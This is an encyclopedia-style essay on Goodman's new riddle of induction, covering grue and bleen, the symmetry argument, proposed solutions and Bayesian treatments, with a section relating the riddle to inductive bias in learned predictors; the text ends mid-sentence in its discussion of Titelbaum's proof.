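# Goodman's new riddle of induction and grue-like concepts in learned predictors

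## Grue, bleen and the problem Goodman posed

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) first set out in 1946 and gave its best-known form in 1954. Induction is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones. For example, every piece of copper tested so far conducts electricity, so the next piece will too. Goodman showed that applying the same rule of induction to the same observations can yield incompatible predictions, depending on the words used to describe those observations. He illustrated this with emeralds and an invented word, "grue". The riddle has a close counterpart in machine learning, where a program must also generalize from a finite set of examples to cases outside it.

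### Two notebooks about the same emeralds

Fix a date t, here 1 January 2036. A predicate is a word or phrase that applies to some things and not to others, as "green" does. Goodman added two predicates to the usual stock of colour words:

- x is grue if and only if x is first examined before t and green, or is not so examined and blue.
- x is bleen if and only if x is first examined before t and blue, or is not so examined and green.

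| Stone | Ordinary word | New word |
|---|---|---|
| First examined in 2020 | green | grue |
| First examined in 2020 | blue | bleen |
| First examined in 2040 | green | bleen |
| First examined in 2040 | blue | grue |

A stone that nobody ever examines falls under the same words as one first examined in 2040.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* puts the argument in terms of a gemologist's notebook. In steps, it goes like this.

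1. By the last day of 2035 the notebook holds a long list of entries: emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on, with no exceptions.
2. The gemologist first examined every one of these stones before t. For such a stone, being grue and being green come to the same thing. She can therefore write a second notebook (emerald 1 is grue, emerald 2 is grue, and so on), and every line of it will be true.
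3. Take a rule that looks like common sense: an F that is G confirms, or lends some support to, the generalization "All Fs are G". From the first notebook the rule gives support to "All emeralds are green". From the second it gives support to "All emeralds are grue", with exactly as many instances behind it.
4. Now consider the first emerald that anyone examines after t. On the first generalization it will be green. On the second it will be grue, and since nobody examined it before t, it can only be grue by being blue.

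No stone is both green and blue all over, so at least one of the two predictions is false. Yet every observation in the second notebook is also in the first.

(Strictly speaking, an emerald is by definition a green stone, the green variety of the mineral beryl, so a blue one is impossible. The example needs "emerald" to mean a stone that gemologists pick out by something other than its colour, and philosophers generally read it that way.)

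The problem extends beyond emeralds. Let "emerose" apply to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, so by the same rule we would conclude that all emeroses are grue, and therefore that roses examined after 2035 will be blue. Goodman claimed that a suitable choice of predicate could give equal support to any prediction about anything. He gave examples but no general proof, which Becker (1977) set out to provide in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*.

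### From Hume's question to Goodman's

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the older problem of induction in 1739–40. In *Again With the Grue!*, Roberts (2014) frames it as the question of what good reason anyone has to expect observed patterns to continue, when nothing in logic or in the concepts requires them to. A prediction about tomorrow's emerald neither reports experience nor follows from such reports, since we can suppose without contradiction that every past emerald was green and the next one is not. Induction's past success does not solve the problem, because inferring that it will keep working is itself an induction. Hume thought people make such predictions because repetition forms a habit. After enough green emeralds, the mind automatically thinks of another green one.

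Goodman (1954), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, defended Hume against the standard complaint that he explained where predictions come from but not whether anyone is entitled to make them. Goodman compared induction with deduction. People justify a deduction by showing that it conforms to the rules of logic, and in Goodman's view the rules are justified only by fitting the particular deductions people accept after reflection. Logicians drop a rule if it licenses an inference that nobody will accept, and they drop an inference if it breaks a rule that nobody will give up. John Rawls later named this mutual adjustment "reflective equilibrium". Goodman thought that induction can be justified only in the same way. In his view, nothing guarantees that the future will resemble the past, and deduction has no independent guarantee either.

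This changes the problem from justifying induction to defining which generalizations are confirmed by their instances.

Confirmation is hard to define. One early idea was that an observation confirms any hypothesis from which it follows. But if we also accept the seemingly harmless principle that whatever confirms a hypothesis confirms its consequences, then every statement confirms every other. For any two statements A and B, A follows from "A and B", so A confirms "A and B". B is a consequence of "A and B", so A also confirms B.

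The philosopher Carl Hempel repaired this in the 1940s by tightening what counts as confirming evidence. Roughly, the evidence must assert of one or a few things what the hypothesis asserts of all things. A piece of copper that conducts electricity passes this test for "All copper conducts electricity", but A on its own does not pass it for "A and B". Goodman thought this was real progress, but the old collapse returns with the emeralds, because "emerald 1 is grue" passes Hempel's test for "All emeralds are grue" just as well as "emerald 1 is green" passes it for "All emeralds are green".

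### Copper and third sons

Goodman gave two ordinary examples before introducing any invented words. The fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but the fact that one man in a lecture room is a third son does not make it more credible that the other men there are. The two generalizations ("All copper conducts electricity" and "All men now in this room are third sons") have the same grammatical and logical form, and each has one positive instance.

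Goodman called the first kind of generalization lawlike and the second accidental. A lawlike generalization can gain credibility from its instances, even if it is false or unimportant to science. An accidental generalization may happen to be true, but even if every man in the room is a third son, learning that some of them are gives no reason to expect that the rest are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that lawlike generalizations, unlike accidental ones, support claims about what would have been true in other circumstances. If the coin in my pocket were copper, it would conduct electricity, but another man would not have been a third son just because he had walked into the room.

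Goodman argued that background knowledge helps only someone who can already tell lawlike hypotheses from accidental ones, which is the ability that needs explaining. Everyone knows that samples of one material tend to be alike in conductivity and that men at a lecture differ in how many older brothers they have. What people know about iron and rubber bears on copper through a broader hypothesis, that every class of things made of the same material is uniform in conductivity. But the same facts are also instances of another broad hypothesis, that every class of things which are either all of one material or all on one desk is uniform in conductivity. Under this second hypothesis, findings about iron would support the claim that everything on Goodman's desk conducts. Nobody accepts it, because the first hypothesis is lawlike and the second is not.

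The term "projectible", from Goodman's earlier paper *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), marks the same distinction for single predicates. A predicate is projectible if it is fit for extending from examined cases to unexamined ones. Everybody agrees that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not, and the new riddle is to say what makes them different.

Most people first object that "grue" has a date in its definition. Goodman replied that a speaker who began with "grue" and "bleen" would need the same date to define "green". The philosopher of science John D. Norton holds that whatever is new in the new riddle depends on this symmetry between the two ways of describing things, but he questions how far the symmetry extends beyond contrived examples.

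### The version in which stones change colour

Many discussions use a different definition of "grue", on which a thing is grue at a given time if it is green and the time is before t, or blue and the time is t or later. This definition is easy to confuse with Goodman's, but it requires a thing that is grue both before and after t to change from green to blue, and Goodman's does not.

An emerald that has been in a museum since 1900 is grue on Goodman's definition because it is green and people examined it before t. It will still be green, and still be grue, in 2050. If all emeralds are grue in his sense, some are green and others are blue, miners happen to dig up all the green ones first, and no stone ever changes color. On the later definition, "All emeralds are grue" means that every emerald on earth, including the museum's, turns blue at the start of 2036.

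One popular reply to the riddle is that stones do not change colour without a cause, and that no one knows of any cause that would act on all emeralds at once on a chosen date. This is a reasonable reply to the later version of the riddle, but it fails against Goodman's own version, which doesn't involve any change of colour. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, warns that some proposed solutions work only against the later definition. Shirley (1981), in *An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle*, argues that Barker and Achinstein misread Goodman's definition, so their arguments are irrelevant to what he wrote.

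Other replies have the opposite limitation and work only when the definition of grue mentions examination. *Counterfactuals and Grue* describes a popular strategy based on the claim that, if nobody had observed an emerald, it would still have been green but would not have been grue. This contrast does not hold on the colour-change version, where whether a stone is grue does not depend on whether anyone looks at it.

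Not everyone thinks the choice of version matters much. Kowalenko (2011), in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction*, notes that Goodman knew the colour-change definition, which Barker and Achinstein introduced in 1960, and used it himself without complaint. Kowalenko also argues that the appeal to causes fails even on that definition, because someone for whom "grue" was a simple colour word would notice no change at t and so nothing that needed a cause. This second point seems right as far as it goes, since the appeal to causes does assume that one counts changes in green and blue. But the argument relies on the symmetry between the vocabularies. Goodman's original definition defeats the appeal to causes without that symmetry, so it is the better test of a proposed solution.

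### Two misreadings

Goodman accepted that emeralds will stay green, writing that "we are well aware which of the two incompatible predictions is genuinely confirmed". He objected that the theory of confirmation could not yield this verdict, which everyone reaches without it. He compared it to a theory that gives the area of a plane figure as half the base times the height without specifying which figures this holds for. The formula is correct for triangles, but it is of little use to someone who does not already know which figures are triangles.

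The riddle also arises with ordinary words, so it is also a misreading to think that banning "grue" would solve it. The third sons already show this, since "third son" is ordinary English. Goodman gave another example from the lecture he was delivering. Every word his audience had heard so far came before the final sentence, but nobody concluded that every word they would hear would do so. He called the strange predicates "clinically pure cases" of a widespread malady. Hume had said that valid predictions follow past regularities, and Goodman objected that past experience contains far too many regularities for this to determine which predictions are valid.

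In an example from the 1946 paper, the problem arises just from how one groups the observations. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, one predicts that the next three will be non-red, non-red, red. If one describes the tosses singly and ignores their order, two thirds of the balls were non-red, and the theory Goodman was examining gives the prediction a degree of confirmation of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.15. If one describes the same tosses in groups of three, all thirty-two groups had the pattern non-red, non-red, red, and the degree of confirmation is 1. The second figure looks better, but putting as much pattern as possible into the description does not solve the problem in general. One could treat ninety-six tosses with no order as a single pattern, and the theory would then give a degree of confirmation of 1 to the prediction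 that the whole sequence repeats exactly.

### Many rules for one set of data

A learned predictor is a system, such as a neural network, whose prediction rule comes from fitting it to examples, called training data, rather than from a programmer writing the rule by hand. To train a system to predict the colours of stones, for instance, each example might pair a description of a stone with its colour. The fitting procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match the colours given.

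In Goodman's first version of the riddle, someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE Day (the end of the war in Europe, in May 1945), and every marble is red. These draws can serve as training data for a predictor that takes the number of a day and gives a colour. "Red every day" fits the data perfectly, but so do "red up to VE Day and not red afterwards", which is the marble counterpart of grue, and "every marble is red except number 100", which doesn't mention time.

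Suppose the predictor has to cover only ten more days, and the only outputs are "red" and "not red". Any combination of answers for those ten days is compatible with a perfect record on the first ninety-nine, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rules fit the training data without error. For day 100, 512 of them predict red and 512 do not. More data from the same period would not help. If the experimenter held back twenty of the ninety-nine draws to test the predictor, as is common practice, all 1,024 rules would pass.

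A learner that makes a prediction for day 100 must therefore favour some of these rules for a reason other than their fit with the data. Whatever makes it favour them is called its inductive bias. The bias may lie in which rules the system can represent, or in a fitting procedure that reaches some rules sooner than others. People have a strong inductive bias too, since hardly anyone who had seen ninety-nine red marbles would bet on the grue-like rule. Goodman wrote in 1946 that people choose which patterns to project by practical criteria that nobody had yet formulated.

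## The symmetry argument: why "green" has no formal advantage over "grue"

The objection to the date in "grue" suggests a simple rule for induction, namely to project only predicates whose definitions contain no date and no "or". Anyone could apply the rule on paper without knowing a thing about emeralds. Goodman's reply, that a grue speaker would need the same date to define "green", leads to an argument that no rule of the kind can work:

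1. Green and blue are definable from grue, bleen and the date t in exactly the way that grue and bleen are definable from green, blue and t.
2. A formal test goes by how a predicate is expressed or defined, for instance by whether the definition contains an "or" or a date. Such a test therefore gives the better mark to whichever pair of words the speaker takes as basic.
3. No neutral fact settles which pair to take as basic.
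4. So no formal test separates projectible predicates from unprojectible ones.

The first premise is a simple, provable point of logic. Philosophers who resist the conclusion mostly attack the second or third premise.

### The four definitions

As before, x is grue if and only if x is first examined before t and green, or is not so examined and blue, and "bleen" swaps the two colours. One can define the old words from the new ones in the same way:

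- x is green if and only if x is first examined before t and grue, or is not so examined and bleen.
- x is blue if and only if x is first examined before t and bleen, or is not so examined and grue.

Both definitions follow from those of "grue" and "bleen". For "green", a stone first examined before t is grue exactly when it is green, and any other stone is bleen exactly when it is green. The definition is therefore correct for every stone, and the same steps work for "blue". The proof does not assume that all stones are green or blue. A ruby is neither grue nor bleen, so the definitions correctly make it neither green nor blue.

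For stones first examined before t, "grue" applies to the green ones and "bleen" to the blue ones, while for all other stones "grue" applies to the blue ones and "bleen" to the green ones. The proof works because the definitions only swap the two words for that second group, and making the same swap twice restores the original words.

*How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton 2003) shows that swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout the definitions of "grue" and "bleen" produces the definitions of "green" and "blue", word for word. Any formal property of "green" therefore has a counterpart for "grue". Appealing to sameness does not break this symmetry. A green emerald found in 2020 and a green one found in 2040 seem alike in a way that two grue emeralds from those years do not, but someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can define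 likeness in her own terms, so that the two grue emeralds are alike and the two green ones differ.

### Judging a predicate by its definition

Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, distinguishes two meanings of a ban on dates. The ban could exclude words that themselves refer to a time. "Grue" passes that test, because the date is only in its definition. Or the ban could exclude words that can be analysed into other terms that refer to a time. That excludes "grue", but it also excludes "green", by the definition above, and every other predicate. To exclude "grue" and keep "green", one has to say which definitions count, and that means saying which words are basic.

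Rudolf Carnap, who was building a formal logic of induction in the 1940s, tried to say this in a reply to Goodman's first paper. He worked with a simple artificial language that has names for individual positions, something like points in space and time, and a stock of primitive (undefined) predicates. He then divided properties into three types:

- Purely qualitative properties are those one can express without naming any individual, such as being blue or not warm.
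- Purely positional properties are those one can express without any primitive predicate, such as being identical with position a.
- Mixed properties are all the rest, such as being red and not identical with position a.

Carnap tentatively answered that purely qualitative properties are projectible, purely positional ones are not, and mixed ones need further study. He classified properties by whether they depend on a particular place or time, so "blue or not warm" is purely qualitative despite the "or". In English, "grue" is mixed, because defining it takes both colour words and a date. Carnap's answer therefore makes "green" projectible but leaves the status of "grue" open.

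Whether a predicate counts as qualitative or positional depends on the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "green" and "blue" are the positional words in a language that starts with "grue" and "bleen". Carnap tried to prevent this by requiring primitive predicates to stand for simple properties, ones that nobody could analyse into simpler components. But a grue speaker will say that grue is simple and that green is a compound of grue, bleen and a date. Goodman concluded that being qualitative is "an entirely relative matter".

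Carnap's condition excludes the grue speaker's language only if green is simple in itself, whoever is speaking. Hilary Putnam, in his foreword to the 1983 edition of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, objected that this makes logic depend on metaphysics. A rule of logic was supposed to be usable by anyone who could read the sentences, but this one is usable only by someone who already knows which properties are simple in reality.

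Putnam's example of length shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on odd words like "grue". Suppose we know only that a rod is at most one metre long, and we assign equal probability to equal intervals of the quantity we choose as basic in our inductive logic. The probability that the rod is at most half a metre long then depends on which quantity we choose.

- If length is basic, the possible values run from 0 to 1 and the hypothesis covers those from 0 to 0.5. Its probability is 0.5.
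- If squared length is basic, the possible values again run from 0 to 1, but the hypothesis now covers only those from 0 to 0.25. Its probability is 0.25.

The hypothesis and the evidence are the same in both cases. The example uses neither a date nor the word "or", so a formal test could not rule out either description on those grounds. Which quantity counts as derived depends on where a speaker starts. We get squared length by multiplying length by itself, but a speaker who began with squared length would define length as its square root. Judgements about which hypothesis is simplest similarly depend on the choice of language.

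The second premise therefore seems correct. Carnap's test could work only if he added a claim about which properties are really simple, and then it would no longer be a formal test. Such a claim might be true, but it would have to come from outside the definitions, so the argument depends on the third premise.

### Telling grue by looking

Richard Swinburne thought that the way people apply "green" and "grue" gives a neutral way to distinguish them. He calls a predicate qualitative if one can tell whether it applies to a thing without knowing how the thing is related to any particular time, place or event, and locational if one cannot. "Green" is qualitative by this standard and "grue" is locational, even though one could define "green" in terms of "grue", because the standard concerns how one finds out that a word applies. Swinburne rejects Goodman's claim of complete relativity because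 we can show that a thing is green without showing what the date is, whether or not the thing is also grue or bleen.

*Proving Grue's Temporality* (2008) illustrates the point with a grue speaker who sees an emerald clearly in good light but cannot say what colour it is until he learns when somebody first observed it. An English speaker can tell the colour just by looking.

Swinburne's rule for induction, in *Projectible predicates* (1969), is that when two generalizations fit the observations equally well but conflict about new cases, we ought not to project a positional predicate in preference to a qualitative one. This is more careful than banning positional predicates, because people reasonably project some of them. For example, they project "lives in the Arctic" from the polar bears they have observed, and that predicate refers to a particular place. The rule excludes such a projection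 only when a qualitative rival fits the observations equally well and predicts something different.

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon appealed to how people learn words. He wanted to start induction from predicates that can be taught by pointing at samples. A parent can teach "green" this way, whereas "grue" seems to need a verbal definition. But learning by pointing is itself an induction. Every sample that a parent points at before 2036 is both green and grue, so the samples alone do not settle what the child will call a stone found in 2040. We are confident that she will go on to call green stones "green" because we know how children generalize.

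Putnam answered both proposals with an imaginary instrument that contains a clock. It flashes a light if the stone in front of it is green and the date is before t, or if the stone is blue and the date is t or later. Someone who has lost track of the date could use it to find out whether a stone is grue, and a teacher could teach the word "grue" by pointing at the stones that make it flash. A defender of "green" could insist on the unaided senses, but that restriction would also exclude "conducts electricity", the predicate in Goodman's own example of a good generalization, because people need a meter to tell that copper conducts.

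The instrument needs more than a clock to handle Goodman's original definition. The museum's old emerald will still be grue after t, but the instrument would detect green and not light up. The essay *What is the New Riddle of Induction?* describes a case from Simon Blackburn's *Reason and Prediction* (1973) that raises the same difficulty. Somebody receives a tray of emeralds after t and cannot tell which are grue without knowing which were examined before t. A better instrument could look up each stone in a register of first examinations.

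Even so, the instrument doesn't fully answer Swinburne. The user may not know the date, but the clock tracks it, so the procedure still depends on time. Swinburne could ask whether detecting a property requires the date at any stage, and detecting green apparently doesn't. A grue speaker will reply that it does if one starts with instruments that detect grue and bleen, because one then needs a clock to tell which stones are green. The dispute is now about which instruments are basic rather than which words are, and a defender of "green" would have to show why an instrument that responds to green is more basic than one that responds to grue.

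### Mr. Green and Mr. Grue paint the grass

Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein imagined a grue speaker in *On the New Riddle of Induction* (1960). *What is the New Riddle of Induction?* describes the test. Mr. Green and Mr. Grue each receive two black-and-white pictures of the same patch of grass, one taken before t and one after, and neither man knows which is which. Mr. Green has to paint the grass green, so he uses green paint on both pictures. Mr. Grue has to paint it grue, which requires green paint for the earlier picture and blue for the later one. Without the dates, he cannot tell which picture gets which color unless he has some kind of extrasensory perception.

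Goodman replied in "Positionality and Pictures", printed directly after their paper. He accepted their colour-change reading of "grue" but denied that pictures break the symmetry. A picture can represent grue grass by being grue, just as a green picture can represent green grass. Joseph Ullian developed a similar reply in 1961. On this view, the test is unfair because the paints come in our colours. If Mr. Grue had grue paint, he could use it for both pictures. If only grue and bleen paint were available, Mr. Green would need to know the dates, because he would have to use grue for the earlier picture and bleen for the later one.

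The essay objects that Mr. Grue couldn't identify the pot. Paint that looks green is grue before t and bleen afterwards, so he would have to know today's date to pick the right pot. This is a good objection if Mr. Grue sees as we do and only talks differently, because he would then need the date to translate "green" and "blue" into "grue" and "bleen".

Suppose instead that grue things look alike to the grue speaker, so that he picks out grue paint as easily as we pick out green. His eyes must then respond differently to the same light before and after t, and on Goodman's original definition they would also have to respond to an object's history. Blackburn held that even extrasensory perception would not remove the asymmetry, because anyone who knows that a thing is grue must also know whether it was examined before t. That seems too strong, because someone who simply saw grueness would not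 have to work out the date, just as we don't have to work out that a stone is not bleen when we see that it is green.

The painting test does find a difference between "green" and "grue", but the difference depends on how human eyes work and on what light carries from a stone to an eye. Nobody could learn either by comparing the four definitions. Barker and Achinstein give a reason to doubt the third premise if it covers facts of every kind, but their argument does not weaken the conclusion about formal tests.

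### The claim that a neutral standpoint exists

Blackburn also argued for an asymmetry on the grounds that projecting "grue" means expecting unexamined emeralds to differ from examined ones, while projecting "green" means expecting them to be alike, as induction favours. But a grue speaker can make the same argument against us. Every emerald so far has been grue, and if we expect emeralds after t to be green, we are expecting them to be bleen.

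Whether anything changes at t also depends on the vocabulary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains using the colour-change definition. If emeralds stay green and sapphires stay blue, an English speaker reports no change, but a grue speaker reports that the emeralds have turned bleen and the sapphires grue. If someone paints an emerald blue at exactly t, the English speaker reports a change and the grue speaker does not. Goodman wrote that "regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere". Gemes, in *The World in Itself*, goes further and uses the riddle to question whether the usual claim that nature is uniform is coherent.

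Frank Jackson looked for a neutral fact in what would have been true of the emeralds if nobody had examined them. *Counterfactuals and Grue* discusses this strategy, which also faces a symmetry objection. Another attempt starts from the mechanism of colour vision, treating the eye and brain as carrying out a procedure that takes in a wavelength of light and outputs a colour. On this view, a procedure that ignores the date provides the neutral standpoint. If two creatures need to know the date to translate between their colour reports, at least one of them is using a procedure that depends on the date.

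Neither creature can tell from the inside whether its own colour words are the neutral ones. But an animal that has to eat blue berries and avoid poisonous green ones needs the same response to the same wavelength every day, and there was never any selection pressure for a switch at the start of 2036. So we can be fairly confident that our colour words are the neutral ones.

This is probably what most people have in mind when they call "grue" artificial, and it's a reasonable argument, but it doesn't give "green" a formal advantage. All the selection took place before t, and until t an animal with the switch would pick exactly the same berries as one without it, so we can't tell from past survival which kind of eye evolved. We favour the ordinary eye because we assume that a hidden switch is an extra complication, which evolution is unlikely to have produced for no benefit. That assumption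 is itself a judgement about which mechanisms are simple and which patterns to expect in nature. A grue speaker could also object to the word "wavelength" and replace it with a grue-like quantity.

### Changing the whole of science

Norton argues that the grue speaker's strategy eventually defeats itself. If the grue speaker has changed only the four colour words, many other facts still hold for one of "green" and "grue" but not the other. For example, gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour, but they don't generally share grue-like properties. This fact justifies inferring from some green emeralds that all emeralds are green, although we know it only from further inductions in gemology and chemistry.

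The grue speaker can respond by also changing the vocabulary of gemology and chemistry, and eventually of all science. Every fact that favours "green" will then have a counterpart in the new vocabulary that favours "grue". Norton replies that a complete change would leave us with two descriptions of the same world. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" could then both be true, each within its own description, much as a length can be 1 in inches and 2.54 in centimetres.

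Norton could not find a simple way to extend the swap of green and grue to all of physics, so he uses a similar case. Suppose that at time t every length doubles, every process takes twice as long, and every mass halves. The speed of light is a length divided by a time, so its numerical value stays the same. Planck's constant, which links the energy of light to its frequency, has units of mass times length squared divided by time, so it is multiplied by ½ × 4 ÷ 2 = 1 and also stays the same. If we ignore gravity, which would reveal the change, no experiment could show that anything had happened.

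Under this description, an emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz before t reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz afterwards, which seems a bigger change than green to blue. But every prism and clock has changed to match, so nobody could notice, and Norton thinks we should say that only the units have changed. Anyone who insists that the two worlds differ must appeal to a fact that neither description can express.

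This leaves Goodman with a dilemma. If the symmetry is incomplete, an account of induction may use the facts that break it. If it is complete, the two hypotheses don't disagree about anything, and there is no reason to want an account that chooses between them. In the emerald case, the symmetry is incomplete. If one gemologist expects the first emerald of 2036 to be green and a colleague expects it to be blue, one of them will be proved wrong, so they disagree about more than words.

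I think Norton's dilemma does defeat the strongest reading of the riddle, on which no account of induction whatever could favour "green".

The facts that break the symmetry between "green" and "grue" come from gemology and chemistry, so they don't undermine the conclusion that "green" has no formal advantage. Norton agrees with this conclusion. He holds that nobody can fully judge an inductive inference by its form alone, because it is always some fact about the subject that licenses the inference.

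### Induction and logical form

Putnam drew the same conclusion from Goodman's argument, that the validity of an inductive inference does not depend on its form. In deduction, by contrast, "All emeralds are green, and this is an emerald, so this is green" is valid, and it stays valid if "grue" or any other predicate replaces "green" throughout. A student can learn the pattern and apply it to subjects she knows nothing about.

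As the two notebooks showed, replacing "green" with "grue" in an induction about emeralds turns a good inference into a bad one. A logician might try to repair the inductive pattern by adding a clause about which predicates are allowed. The symmetry argument shows that this fails if the clause refers only to how the predicates are defined, because a grue speaker can adopt it word for word and use it to exclude "green". To prevent this, the clause must also refer to something else, such as what people have predicted in the past or what the world is like.

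## Equal evidence and unequal priors: the riddle in probability theory

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them using Bayes' rule. They give each hypothesis a prior, a probability that reflects their expectations about the world before they count the evidence. Two hypotheses that fit the observed emeralds equally well can have very different priors, so a Bayesian can expect emeralds to be green in 2036 without finding any fault in the definition of "grue". But it is hard to explain why the green hypothesis should have the higher prior.

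### A million green stones

Let E be the evidence that every emerald examined so far is green. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, and P(E | H), called the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if H is true. Dividing the rule for "All emeralds are green" by the rule for "All emeralds are grue" removes P(E):

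P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = [P(E | all green) / P(E | all grue)] × [P(all green) / P(all grue)]

The all-green and all-grue hypotheses both imply that every emerald examined before t is green. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, and the ratio of the two probabilities does not change. Someone who starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favor of all-green, or with even odds, will have the same odds after examining a million green emeralds before t.

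The first emerald examined in 2036 will distinguish all-green from all-grue. If it is green, its likelihood under all-grue is 0, which rules out that hypothesis. But a similar hypothesis with its date set at 2037 will survive, with the same odds against all-green as before.

### Whether the stones support both hypotheses equally

Goodman held that green emeralds do not confirm "All emeralds are grue" at all. In *No Model, No Inference*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober argues that they do, if confirming a hypothesis means raising its probability. When a hypothesis H implies the evidence E, Bayes' rule reduces to P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E), which is greater than P(H) unless P(H) = 0 or P(E) = 1. So green emeralds confirm both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue."

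Whether the green stones confirm both hypotheses equally depends on how one measures support. Suppose all-green has a prior probability of 0.4995 and all-grue 0.0005, and the remaining half goes to hypotheses that a long run of green stones refutes. That run doubles both probabilities, to 0.999 and 0.001, so the support is equal if measured by the ratio of new to old probability. If it is measured by the difference, as Sober prefers, all-green gains 0.4995 and all-grue only 0.0005. But Sober also shows that all-green gains more by this measure exactly when it has the higher prior. On either measure, then, the stones alone give no reason to prefer all-green.

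Sober also separates confirming a generalization from confirming a prediction about the next case. Someone fills an urn with a thousand balls from a source that is half red and half green, and 250 draws from the urn all come up green. This makes it more probable than before that every ball in the urn is green, simply because 250 chances for a red ball have passed. Yet Sober puts the chance that the next ball is green at 0.5, as it was at the start. (This is exactly right only if one sets each ball aside after drawing it. Sober has the balls put back, in which case the next draw may repeat a ball already seen, and the chance rises to about 0.6.)

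It would be a fluke if all the balls in the urn were green, so Sober concludes that instances can confirm an accidental generalization as well as a lawlike one. Goodman could answer that he tied confirmation to what an instance shows about other instances, and that one ball's color shows nothing about the color of the others in the urn. This is partly a dispute over the word "confirm", but the urn does show that past green stones raise the probability of a green one tomorrow only if the prior already links the two.

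For emeralds, Sober suggests the link comes from believing that they share a microstructure and that microstructure fixes colour. This belief goes beyond the stones examined so far, and Sober thinks some such assumption is unavoidable. He is not a Bayesian. He doubts that a general hypothesis has an objective prior unless some chance process made it true or false, and he regards a purely personal prior as a fact only about the person who holds it.

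The philosopher of science Branden Fitelson questions the step from confirmation to what anyone should believe. *In Banff* (2007), a report of a talk he gave, describes his comparison with deductive logic. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. Critics called relevantists think this is absurd, because nobody who finds a contradiction in her beliefs should then believe everything. A defender can reply that entailment and rational inference are different. Fitelson defends Carnap's inductive logic in the same way. That E confirms both hypotheses is a fact about how statements are related, and a further principle has to connect it with what the gemologist has reason to believe.

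The obvious candidate is the requirement of total evidence, under which people should apply inductive logic to everything they know. But the gemologist already knows E, so relative to her knowledge E has probability 1 and cannot raise the probability of anything else. By this principle, E would support neither hypothesis. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and Fitelson thinks it is closely connected to Goodman's riddle. His reply defends inductive logic well against the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't help the gemologist decide what to expect of the first emerald of 2036.

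### When nobody knows the date

Goodman fixed t in advance. Suppose instead that a switch might come on any day, and that each day there is a chance h that newly examined emeralds will be blue from then on. If we are sure that h is one in a thousand, the chance of a switch tomorrow is one in a thousand however many green days have passed, because we have assumed that the days are independent.

Now suppose that we do not know h, and give equal prior probability to equal intervals of h between 0 and 1.

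1. The chance of n days without a switch is the average of (1 − h)ⁿ over all values of h, which is 1/(n + 1).
2. The chance of n + 1 such days is, in the same way, 1/(n + 2).
3. So after n days without a switch, the chance that tomorrow also passes without one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the risk of a switch is 1/(n + 2).

The risk is 1/2 before any observations, 1/100 after 98 days and 1/10,000 after 9,998 days, or about 27 years. Past observations now affect the risk because a long uneventful run is evidence that h is small.

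Even so, a small risk of a switch tomorrow does not make it likely that all emeralds are green. After n quiet days, the chance of m more quiet days is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 27 quiet years, the chance of a switch in the next 27 is therefore about even, and the chance that no switch ever comes is zero. That last chance can be above zero only if the prior gives some probability to h = 0. If half the prior probability goes to h = 0 and the rest is spread evenly as before, the probability that no switch ever comes rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n quiet days.

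This is consistent with the earlier result, in which the odds stayed at 999 to 1. On the prior just described, the odds of a switch on day k against all-green start at 1 to k(k + 1) and stay there until day k arrives. The total risk of a switch falls only because the early dates pass without one and are ruled out.

### The same prior over grue and bleen

A uniform prior over h expresses uncertainty about departures from green. A grue speaker can instead put a uniform prior over the daily chance that new emeralds stop being grue. After n days of grue emeralds, she assigns probability 1/(n + 2) to tomorrow's not being grue. If tomorrow is t, a new grue emerald will be blue. So after 98 days, we expect a green emerald with probability 0.99 and she expects a blue one with probability 0.99, although we used the same formula and observed the same emeralds.

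Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, works through the smallest case, with two emeralds and t falling between them. Writing G for green and B for blue, there are four possible sequences, and three priors that each treat something equally:

| What gets equal probability | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second is green if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
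| Each number of green stones | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each number of grue stones | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Giving every sequence of colours the same prior probability makes learning impossible, even though it sounds like the fairest choice. After 99 green emeralds, the chance that the hundredth is green is still 1/2. Neth explains that the same idea lies behind the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning, according to which all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy if every possible pattern is equally probable. The 1,024 rules for Goodman's marbles are a small example, since they are evenly split on the colour for day 100.

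As with Putnam's rod, the answer depends on which possibilities one chooses to treat as equally likely. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that Bayesians need more than evidence and probability to reach any useful conclusion. Proposals include setting priors by description length (the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis) and learning them from experience with other kinds of things.

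### Titelbaum's proof

One might blame the priors for all this and hope for a theory in which evidence favours one hypothesis over another without them. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proves that this hope fails under quite weak assumptions. He considers a relation that holds when a body of evidence favours one hypothesis over another, whoever is judging, and makes these assumptions about it:

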